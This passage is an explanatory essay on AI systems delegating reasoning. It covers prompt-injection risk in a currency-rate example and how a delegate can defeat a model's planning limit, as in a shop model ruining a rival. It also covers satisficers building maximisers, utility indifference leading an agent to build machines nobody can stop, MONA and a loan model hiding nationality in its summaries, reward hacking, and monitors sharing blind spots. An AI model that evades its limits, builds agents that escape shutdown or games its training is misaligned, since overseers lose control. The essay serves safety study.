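| Searches the live web, with access to client files | Anything in those files | The release of client data |
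| Does the same, with permission to make payments | Anything in those files | The release of client data or a payment to the attacker |

The agent could return the correct rate in all four cases. Software can also enforce some of these limits without relying on the model to recognise an attack. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes Microsoft's FIDES, which restricts how information flows through an agent system. A similar rule could require an employee to approve any payment the bank's agent tries to make after reading an unknown web page.

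The stored table of exchange rates has a drawback too, since this morning's rate may be out of date by the afternoon. A currency trader would need the live rate, but could get it through a connection that accepts only a pair of currencies and returns only a number.

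## Safety guarantees when the reasoning is delegated

A model connected to another capable model can receive a whole plan from it, rather than a single fact such as an exchange rate. This matters for safety even if nobody attacks the connection. Developers train and test a model so that they can guarantee, for example, that it plans only a short way ahead or stops when told to. Those guarantees don't cover another model that it consults or builds.

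### How a delegate gets around a limit

Suppose a shop owner lets M set the price of one product each week. She wants to compete with the shop next door but not ruin it, which would take weeks of selling at a loss. M's developer has therefore limited M to working out effects up to one week ahead. The product earns $100 a week at a price of $10 and loses $50 a week at $6, so M chooses $10.

M then gets access to N, a stronger model without this limit, and asks it for the best price. N works out that ten weeks at $6 would close the rival shop, after which the owner could charge $15 and earn $300 a week. Over a year, this plan earns

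10 × (−50) + 42 × 300 = $12,100

compared with $5,200 at a constant $10. N answers "$6". M checks that there is enough stock for the week and sets the price. It asks again every week and follows N's advice until the rival closes. M never looked more than a week ahead, so it would still pass every test of its limit, but it has carried out the kind of plan that the limit was there to prevent.

Other guarantees can fail in the same way. M's developer may never have rewarded it for long-term profit, while N's developer rewarded N for little else. If N has written a program that sets the prices automatically, the program will keep charging $6 even if the owner switches M off in week five. The rival shop closes whether or not people consider N part of the system.

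### Armstrong's argument about satisficers

M consulted N in this example only because N was available. Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) gives a reason why a restrained agent might seek out an unrestrained one.

A *maximiser* chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A *satisficer* accepts any action that brings expected utility up to a target. If its target is nine paperclips, it can stop once it is 90% sure it has made ten. This seems safer than a maximiser, which might use everything it could reach to make more paperclips.

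But by the measure of expected utility, a maximiser with the same goal does at least as well:

E(U, if a maximiser is at work) ≥ E(U, if a satisficer is at work)

If a satisficer needs a complicated strategy to reach its target and can easily rewrite its own code, the easiest way to succeed may be to turn itself into a maximiser. Armstrong wrote about an agent that changes itself. Commenters on his post added that it could build a separate maximiser instead, and one warned that this "minion" might continue unsupervised after the satisficer had reached its target.

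Another reader's example shows why a satisficer might need to do this. Sally, who has a target of nine paperclips, enters a game show where she gets eight if she loses a coin toss. If she wins, she can take nine or turn them down and get ten. As a satisficer she would take the nine, so her average before the toss is 8.5, which is below her target. A maximiser would choose ten and average nine. Sally can therefore reach her target by becoming a maximiser, or by sending one in her place if the rules allow it.

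The argument assumes that making a maximiser is easy and that nobody penalises the agent for making one. One commenter thought that a satisficer might prefer modest requests, because trying to take over the world would provoke opposition. The argument also assumes that the agent values results above its target. If ten paperclips are worth no more to Sally than nine, her average is 8.5 either way and she gains nothing by switching. Armstrong replied that such an agent is already a maximiser, with an upper limit on its utility. He expected it to count its paperclips obsessively to make sure it had enough.

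Even with these assumptions, the inequality shows only that the target alone doesn't prevent a satisficer from building a maximiser, not that the satisficer will build one. When several actions reach the target, the satisficer needs another rule to choose between them, and a designer could write that rule to exclude unrestrained delegates. Armstrong thought that banning every version of the trick would need "exceedingly well programmed criteria".

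### Shutdown and the agents an agent builds

An agent is *corrigible* if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or switch it off. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets out what this would require of an agent with a shutdown button. One requirement is that the agent should have an incentive to build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.

The paper shows how an agent can meet other requirements and fail this one. An agent with a task normally has a reason to stop people from pressing the button, because it achieves less once it is off. A technique called *utility indifference* removes this reason by compensating the agent for the shutdown. If nobody presses the button, the agent's utility is U_N, its score for the ordinary task. If someone does, its utility is U_S + f, where U_S is a score for shutting down properly and

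f = E(U_N, if nobody presses) − E(U_S, if someone presses)

The designers calculate f separately for each action the agent could take before it learns whether anyone has pressed the button.

In the paper's example, an agent is about to write software for heavy machinery on a building project. Suppose the project is worth 100 to the agent if the machines ignore the button and 99 if they obey it, because making them obey takes a little extra work. After a press, U_S is 0 if the machines stop and −1,000 if they don't.

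For machines that stop, f is 99 − 0 = 99, so the agent gets 99 whether or not anyone presses the button. For machines that don't stop, f is 100 + 1,000 = 1,100, and the agent gets 100 either way. It therefore builds machines that nobody can stop, although it still shuts itself down. Soares and colleagues prove that it would make this choice no matter how small the saving or how great the harm.

Leaving out f brings back the original problem. With a 10% chance of a press, the agent would expect 0.9 × 99 = 89.1 from machines that stop and 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10 from machines that don't. It would therefore build machines that stop, but it would also want to keep people away from the button.

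The proof assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and acts once before it learns about the button and once after. It also assumes that the programmers can define a safe shutdown, an assumption that Soares and colleagues call unrealistic. Developers don't build current language models around such a formula, so the theorem doesn't predict how they will behave, but it shows that obeying a shutdown command and caring whether one's delegates obey it are separate properties.

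In 2015, Soares and colleagues knew of no formula that met all their requirements. An agent that had to preserve shutdown no matter what might waste enormous resources checking that it could still stop. They also doubted that penalties would work, because the agent would look for actions that the penalty's definition missed. For example, a penalty for building agents without shutdown buttons wouldn't stop the agent from hiring an existing one.

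### Does long-range planning have to happen somewhere?

A developer might try to avoid these problems by building a system entirely from short-sighted parts. Evan Hubinger's *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (evhub, 2021) proposed aiming for *myopic* agents, which care only about their next action. In the comments, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that a powerful AI would have to do tasks such as designing a microscopic machine that works over hours or days. Such a task would still require looking further ahead, even if every part of the system were short-sighted.

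Another commenter restated the objection as a kind of conservation law, and Yudkowsky endorsed the restatement. In this version, if an AI's plans succeed in producing chosen, far-reaching effects, the AI must have reasoned about those effects. Dividing the work among several reasoners would only move this reasoning elsewhere.

The shop example shows how that can happen. Suppose 52 planners each handle one week. The last planner works out what its week will earn with the rival open or closed, and passes these figures back. Each earlier planner adds its own week's profit, chooses the better price for every situation the rival could be in, and passes back the totals. The first planner learns that the rest of the year is worth $12,150 if the shop undercuts its rival this week and $11,800 if it doesn't. It compares

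−50 + 12,150 = $12,100 with 100 + 11,800 = $11,900

and chooses $6. Each planner calculated the effects of only one week, but together they found N's plan. This method is called dynamic programming.

Alex Turner, another researcher, gave a more general argument for the claim. Someone who must reach a store by one of two roads, either of which may be closed, needs a plan that works whichever one is closed. A complicated plan can run into many obstacles, so a system that reliably carries it out must adapt to the ones that arise. The argument is strongest when mistakes have serious consequences. A driver who hasn't planned for roadblocks can still reach the store by turning round at one and trying the other road, but a system that gets only one attempt can't rely on trying again.

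### Supervised steps without a dangerous planner

Donald Hobson suggested in the same discussion that engineers could design tiny machines by doing all the long-term planning themselves and giving a computer only narrow searches. One search might try every arrangement of 100 atoms to find the one that best transmits a turning force, and another might look for the smallest working logic gate. The engineers would inspect each result and could then copy an existing processor design using the new gates.

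This is compatible with the conservation claim, which requires the reasoning to happen somewhere but doesn't require a dangerous machine to do it. It also resembles Ought's proposal to divide research into steps that people can judge. Its weakness is that people must be able to plan the whole project. If the shop owner approves $6 every week because N's advice has usually been good, N is still the planner.

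Hubinger accepted the conservation claim but replied that he used "myopia" to describe what an agent wants, not what it reasons about. A model could think about next year's effects to give the answer a trustworthy adviser would give, without caring what happened next year, so it would have no motive to deceive anyone. A commenter objected that a model imitating a deceptive adviser would also deceive, and Hubinger agreed that the adviser has to be safe.

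He also listed a remaining problem, which was to stop a myopic agent from creating agents that aren't myopic. He considered this fairly easy to solve and cited LCDT, a decision rule under which an agent reasons as if it couldn't influence other agents. Joe Collman, another commenter, agreed that LCDT removes the unwanted incentives but expected an agent using it to be "too broken to do anything useful".

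### Approval instead of consequences

Ordinary reinforcement learning resembles the chain of 52 planners, because it credits each action with the rewards that follow. Google DeepMind researchers Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tried to break this chain. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The training signal for each step is

reward = immediate reward + approval

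where approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. The overseer gives it without seeing what the step leads to, and training passes nothing back from later steps.

Under ordinary training, M could learn to charge $6 because that price would get some of the credit for later profits, despite the first week's loss. Under MONA, that price earns a reward of −50 plus whatever approval the owner gives it. If she sees no good reason to sell at a loss, she gives it no approval, and M learns to charge $10 even if she never discovers the plan to ruin her rival.

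Farquhar and colleagues tested this with a model that reviewed loan applications. It first summarised each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always matched the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow matched it 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summary, although a monitor penalised any mention of it. In one case, it described the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. Under MONA, changing the nationality made no difference to its decisions.

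The problem returned when the researchers delegated the approval to a frozen model, one that was no longer learning. The frozen model made a decision from each summary, and the score for that decision served as the approval. The model in training again learned to signal nationality through tone, and the frozen model's decisions reflected that signal. MONA had removed the learning model's incentive to cooperate with its own later steps, but not its incentive to cooperate with another model.

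An overseer who relies on a stronger predictor faces a similar risk. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a prediction market, whose traders might notice the hidden signal and forecast a high reward without explaining why. In the shop, the owner might use N's estimates of what the rest of the year is worth after each price, $12,150 and $11,800, as her approval. MONA would then train M to charge $6.

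A delegate can also fit a long plan into one step. MONA treats everything that happens before the next reward or response as a single step, so asking the delegate to manage prices for a year could count as one. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to keep each step too small to cause unacceptable harm. With a powerful delegate, this means limiting what it can do in response to a single call.

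The MONA paper proves that MONA gives an agent no incentive to control later states or rewards. The proof concerns the agent's own training, so it doesn't cover N's goals. It also doesn't guarantee that the agent will never find a harmful plan by chance. An experiment with two agents that could collude in auctions was inconclusive, because stable collusion didn't emerge even under ordinary training.

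It is also unclear how well MONA works with an imperfect overseer. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) studied this in a small grid puzzle where an agent can block a camera and collect its reward twice. In the original results, an agent cheated 91.5% of the time after ordinary training and never after MONA with a perfect overseer. With the best overseer trained on examples, Heath observed no cheating, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with the perfect overseer. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, while the original runs lasted about a million, so the agent may not have learned enough to cheat.

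### Own reasoning or wider guarantees

Requiring M to do its own reasoning would have protected the rival shop, since M chose $10 when it reasoned alone. But that rule would also forbid M from using a calculator, which can't plan anything, and it wouldn't help if M itself could secretly plan a year ahead. A better rule would require each safety guarantee to cover every delegate that could defeat it.

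A shutdown guarantee can be checked largely part by part. If M, N and every program they have started stop safely on command, little is left running. A limit on how far ahead the system plans is harder to check, because each of the 52 planners would pass a test of its own horizon. The developer also has to test the combined system, for instance in a scenario where it could ruin a rival by selling at a loss for ten weeks.

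If another company runs N and won't allow such tests, the developer can restrict M's requests to N. M could request a forecast of next week's demand but not a recommended price, and the software could reject any reply that isn't a single number. These restrictions also limit leaks and injected instructions, but N could still distort its forecasts to steer M's prices, so the owner should compare the forecasts with actual sales.

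Requiring the AI to do its own reasoning makes sense when neither tests nor a narrow channel can make N safe enough. The shop would then lose N's advice, which might be valuable for ordinary decisions such as how much stock to order before a holiday. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how much harm an unrestrained plan could do.

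## Which tasks require the system's own reasoning

Making M reason alone would be a strict rule, and a weaker one can often give the same protection at a lower cost. Anyone who uses an AI system can choose from four requirements:

- Own reasoning: the model itself carries out the steps from question to answer.
- Independence: any reasoner can do the work, provided it doesn't use a named source, such as another doctor's diagnosis.
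- Approved delegate: the system can outsource reasoning, but only to tools, models or people that the user has vetted for the task.
- Disclosure: the system can take any route but has to report which one it took.

Own reasoning doesn't guarantee independence, since models can share errors without any contact.

### Six questions

To choose a requirement, the user can ask these questions in order:

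1. Can someone check the answer completely, and confirm that it answers the right question? If so, the user doesn't have to trust whoever produced it, and a brief disclosure is enough unless a later question calls for more. If not, the disclosure has to contain enough detail for someone to judge the steps.
2. Does the user want the answer as evidence about the system? Evidence about the model alone requires own reasoning. Evidence about a finished product requires the tools that its users will have.
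3. Will the delegate be available when the system needs the skill? If not, the model has to manage without it.
4. Does the answer have to be independent of another source? If so, neither the system nor its delegates can use that source.
5. Can the information leave the user's control? If not, the system needs an approved delegate, such as a program on the user's own computer.
6. Do the system's safety guarantees cover the delegate? If not, the user has to restrict the delegate or find another, and fall back on own reasoning if neither is possible.

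A complete check of a well-stated question meets two of the four conditions for judging a system by its results alone, and the remaining questions mostly address the other two. The questions about evidence and availability come early because their answers can require the system to do its own reasoning. If the model makes no external calls, there is no delegate to approve, so the user can skip the last two questions. After settling the requirement, the user looks for the cheapest route it allows.

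The Google DeepMind paper *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) uses some of the same criteria. It notes that people can delegate a mathematical proof without trusting the delegate, because the result is easy to verify. It adds that a task requiring a lot of sensitive background exposes more private information. It also considers whether the result is reversible, so an agent that only drafts an email can use a less trusted delegate than one that sends it.

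### Ten tasks

The table applies the questions to ten tasks:

| Task | What decides the case | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in a report | Anyone can repeat the calculation | Disclosure of the figures and the formula |
| Lean proof of a carefully stated theorem | Lean checks every step | Disclosure of the axioms and any earlier work |
| Literature review | A reader can't see which studies the system left out | Disclosure of the searches and selection rules |
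| Test of what a model can do alone | The answer is evidence about the model | Own reasoning |
| Training a robot to judge distances offline | The specialist model won't be available | Own reasoning in the final test |
| Second medical opinion | It has to catch the first doctor's mistakes | Independence from the first opinion, with approved delegates for patient data |
| Monitoring another AI | It has to catch that AI's mistakes and misconduct | Independence from the monitored AI |
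| Forecast to pool with others | Pooling would count a copied forecast twice | Independence from the other forecasts |
| Analysis of confidential data | The data can't leave the company | Approved delegate |
| Setting prices under a limit on planning | A delegate could defeat the limit | Approved delegate, or own reasoning if none is safe |

Only two of the ten tasks always require the system's own reasoning, and price-setting sometimes does. These tasks illustrate the questions and aren't a sample of real work, so the proportion means little. But both tasks that always require it are jobs for developers and testers. Their customers usually want an answer, and a weaker requirement is often enough for them.

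Even in the strict cases, the system can have help during training. Only the finished robot has to work without the specialist model, so its developer can use the model for most of the training, as Cui and colleagues did with the tools they gradually withdrew.

Whether a task requires the system's own reasoning can also depend on the task's purpose. A model that adds up a column of figures for a report should use a calculator, but it must do the addition itself if it is being tested on how well it adds.

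### Second opinions, monitors and pooled forecasts

A second opinion can easily lose its independence. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave 61 published medical cases to eight language models in 21 configurations. Each configuration proposed diagnoses twice, first from the case alone and then with an expert doctor's list and an instruction to do its own analysis. The share of runs that matched at least three of the doctor's diagnoses rose from 65.8% to 93.5%.

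Some of this change was useful. The expert's list always included the right diagnosis, and the models named it 20.4 percentage points more often after they saw the list. But when the researchers supplied a misleading list without the right diagnosis, the models named it 5.4 points less often on average, and GPT-4o named it 29.8 points less often. Seven configurations, mostly those with large reasoning budgets, showed no statistically significant drop. Newer models may be misled even less, but a doctor can easily avoid the problem by getting the system's opinion before she shares her own.

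The system can search medical journals or consult a specialist model instead of doing all the reasoning itself, provided that neither it nor the specialist has seen the first opinion. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) recommends a similar rule for groups of AI agents that discuss a case. A later agent gives more reason to trust the conclusion only if it re-examines the source material and contributes something, such as new evidence or a challenge to an unsupported claim. An agent's title, such as "radiologist", isn't a reason to trust it more.

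Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) argue in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* that health systems should choose AI tools partly by how much the tools' failures overlap with their doctors'. Suppose a doctor misses 100 of 1,000 fractures. One AI system misses only 50, but the doctor misses the same 50, so together they miss 50. Another system misses 100, but the doctor misses only 10 of those, so together they miss 10. The less accurate system is the better choice for this doctor, as long as someone follows up every fracture that either the doctor or the AI reports and the two systems raise similar numbers of false alarms.

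Monitoring another AI raises the same problem. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found, as Kim and colleagues did, that more capable models make more similar mistakes, so a strong monitor may overlook another strong model's mistakes. A monitor from a different developer should help somewhat, especially if it has a different base architecture.

An AI system that reviews code written by another AI needs a separate description of what the code should do, according to *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026). Without one, even a different model can only compare code with code, and can't tell whether it does what the user wanted. A monitor therefore also needs written rules about what the monitored AI is allowed to do. The monitor can run programs and consult other models, but it shouldn't rely on the monitored AI's own account of its actions.

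Adding more monitors and taking a vote may achieve little. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. On questions that models got wrong, an average of 87% of the failing models chose the same wrong option. But on 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. A monitoring team might do better to have a person review every disagreement, if there are few enough.

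Forecasts by different models can also be too similar to be worth pooling. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. For human forecasters, it gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3. If three unbiased forecasters have the same typical error e, and each pair of them has an error correlation of r, the typical error of their average is

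e · √((1 + 2r) / 3)

With r at 0.77, averaging the three models reduces the error by only 8%, to 0.92e. With r at 0.2, as for three people, averaging reduces it by 32%, to 0.68e.

A forecaster that is less accurate than the others can still improve a combined forecast if it makes different mistakes. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that its AI system was less accurate than busy prediction markets but that its forecasts diversified the market consensus. If the system had copied the market price, its score would have improved, but combining its forecasts with the market's would have added nothing.

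### The regress argument

Most of these tasks allow some outsourcing, but the regress argument holds that a system couldn't outsource everything. To use a delegate, a system has to decide what to ask, whom to ask and whether the reply answers the question. It could let an adviser make these decisions, but it would then have to choose the adviser and judge the advice. Another adviser could help with that, but someone would have to choose that adviser too. Eventually, someone has to make a judgement without asking anyone else.

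Nguyen, in *Expertise and the Fragmentation of Intellectual Autonomy*, discusses a strong version of this argument by the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who thinks only an expert can recognise another expert. *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth* argues similarly that even if someone knew how to turn a billion dollars into a cure for cancer, Jeff Bezos couldn't tell that person from the thousands who wrongly claim to know. If this is true of AI systems, a model can safely delegate only work it could have done itself.

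Nguyen replies that non-experts can often judge an expert by results. Anyone can test an axe-thrower by handing her an axe and pointing to a target. People who can't follow aeronautical engineering can see that planes rarely fall out of the sky. Results in one field can also support trust in another. If nuclear reactors work, and their engineers rely on theoretical physics, a non-expert has some reason to trust the physicists too.

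Checking a delegate's work can therefore be much easier than doing it. A model that struggles to factor 2,702 can check a delegate's answer by multiplying 2, 7 and 193. But the model needs a test it can apply. Bezos's problem remains difficult because he would have to wait years to find out whether a proposed cure worked.

Another reply is that a designer can choose the delegate in advance, so the model never has to. The bank's software could send every currency conversion to the same calculator and stored table of rates. Tomašev and colleagues describe current systems of AI agents as dividing up work by similarly fixed and highly constrained rules.

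This works well if the designer can predict the questions. But if an employee asks the bank's system to convert a payment from last March, a fixed rule would use this morning's rate and give the wrong answer, even though the table and calculator both worked correctly. Either the designer has to anticipate such requests, or the model has to detect that the table has rates for the wrong date.

Nguyen gives a human example of the same problem. A physical therapist recommends an exercise to a patient whose shoulders are stiff from working at a laptop. It helps, so the patient teaches it to friends, without knowing that it doesn't help stiffness caused by a car accident. A fuller explanation might not prevent this, because the patient could feel more confident without learning all the exceptions.

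Nguyen proposes limiting what passes between experts and non-experts. A laboratory can give exact instructions for collecting a blood sample and return a single measurement, along with a list of things that might have gone wrong. The bank's table could similarly return the date with every rate and reject requests for dates it doesn't cover. This leaves the designer fewer cases to anticipate and the model fewer chances to misuse a correct result.

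The regress argument shows that someone has to judge without delegating, but that doesn't have to be the model. For a narrow system with predictable questions, the designer can do most of the judging once, in advance. A general assistant has to do more of it during the task, because nobody can list all the questions it will face. Current systems are weak at this, since models often misjudge the results their tools return.

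A request can also pass down a chain of AI agents without anyone judging it. Tomašev and colleagues warn that each agent may comply as long as the request breaks no explicit rule. A small misunderstanding at the start can then reach the end. They recommend that agents question ambiguous requests or ask a person to confirm them.

### Copies, sub-agents, notes and code

A model can delegate work to a system so closely connected to it that it isn't obvious whether this counts as outsourcing. Whether it does depends on why the user cares how the model reached the result.

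Reasoning by a copy of the same model comes closest to the model's own reasoning. In Michael Swanwick's novel *Stations of the Tide*, a bureaucrat makes mental copies of himself to do separate tasks. Nguyen borrows this idea and imagines copies that report only their conclusions. He thinks relying on them would still be thinking for oneself, much like relying on a conclusion one reached ten years ago and can no longer reconstruct. On this view, a test of a model's own ability can allow copies with the same weights, as long as the tester counts their tokens towards the model's budget.

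A copy of the system can't give an independent second opinion, because it has the same systematic faults. It can only help average out random variation. *AIA Forecaster* measured this with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a forecast probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A single run scored 0.1199, while a supervising agent that combined ten runs scored 0.1125. Part of this improvement came from extra searches the supervisor made when the runs disagreed.

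A sub-agent may be a copy of the main model or a different model with specialist training. Nguyen imagines sending copies of himself to graduate school in different fields. They would no longer think as he does, but he could still trust their intentions. A test of the main model should therefore exclude specialist sub-agents, while a test of the whole product should include them. A sub-agent whose abilities are fully known is easier to approve than an unfamiliar outside agent, but the system's safety guarantees still have to cover it.

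Notes that a model saved from its own derivation are like Nguyen's conclusion from ten years ago. If the model copied the answer from a website last week, reading it from the notes today is still copying. Each note should therefore record where its content came from. Before a capability test, the tester should delete any notes from earlier attempts, since they may contain the answers. A robot that must work offline can use its notes freely if they are stored on board.

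A model should be allowed to run code it wrote itself in a test of programming, but not in a test of arithmetic. An offline robot can use a program it wrote if its own computer can run it. A shutdown guarantee has to cover any program the system runs, no matter who wrote it.

### Ways to state the requirement

Once users or testers have chosen a requirement, they need a rule that enforces it. Each of the usual rules misses something:

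| Rule | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Closed-book rule: no external calls | Answers that the model recalls from its training data |
| List of permitted sources | Answers posted on a permitted site or passed on by a permitted tool |
| Disclosure | Sources that the system leaves out or presents as its own analysis |
| Retest without tools | How the system reached its original answer |
| Grading of conduct | Anything missing from the record, and false steps that convince the grader |

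CAISI runs its coding tests fully offline but lets models install software packages and visit certain websites in cybersecurity tests. A closed-book rule works best with new questions.

Rules can also be too strict. In one cybersecurity test, CAISI used to forbid models from looking up any further details about a software flaw. It now lets them download and study the software's source code, as human researchers would, but still forbids published analyses and attack code. Another new rule fails any model that produces the required effect without using the named flaw. That rule would be too strict for a test of how dangerous the model is.

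Asking a system afterwards what influenced its second medical opinion would be a poor safeguard. Lopez and colleagues point out that diagnoses taken from the doctor can look like the model's own analysis, even when the model has instructions not to copy. Controlling what the system sees is more reliable.

A retest without tools suits the offline robot, because its developer wants to know what the robot can do, not how it got an earlier answer. A retest is less useful for finding out whether a model cheated, because a model that copied an answer may also be able to derive it, and one that derived it may fail the retest by chance.

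Grading a system's conduct comes closest to checking how it reached its result. OpenAI announced in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 2026) that it was expanding its use of graders that assess "not only whether a task was completed, but how". CAISI also expects evaluators to increasingly examine how models solve tasks.

Fan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents*, show one way to include such a grade in training. They trained a grader to read the record of an agent's attempt, criticise it and score it from 0 to 1. The agent's reward was

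reward = correctness + 0.3 × conduct score

Grading an agent's conduct can improve its results as well as the way it works. With this reward, an agent based on Qwen3-8B got 36.9% of the text questions right on GAIA, a test for general AI assistants, compared with 34.0% when the reward covered only correctness. When training also used the grader's written criticism, the figure rose to 43.7%.

But a small bonus for good conduct doesn't rule out copying. If a right answer earns 1, an agent that copies it earns at least 1 even with a conduct score of zero, while an agent that reasons well but gets the wrong answer earns at most 0.3. Training would still favour copying whenever the agent couldn't solve the problem. This isn't a fault in the study, since Fan and colleagues wanted to improve reasoning, not to enforce a rule. A developer who wants to ban copying can withhold credit for a correct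 answer when the agent has copied it, much as CAISI recommends marking attempts that break the rules as failures.

Such a penalty is fair only if the grader is accurate. Suppose 20 of 1,000 attempts break a rule, and the grader catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of the honest attempts. It would flag 18 violations and 49 honest attempts, so 73% of the flagged attempts would be honest. CAISI deliberately began with graders that flagged too much, then had people review the results and refined the instructions. It also found that graders were more reliable when they could compare an attempt with the intended solution.

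Combining several graders, as CAISI also does, can reduce false alarms further. If three graders like the one in the example made independent errors, and an attempt failed only when at least two flagged it, together they would catch about 19 of the 20 violations and fail only about seven honest attempts. The real improvement would probably be smaller because language models tend to share errors.
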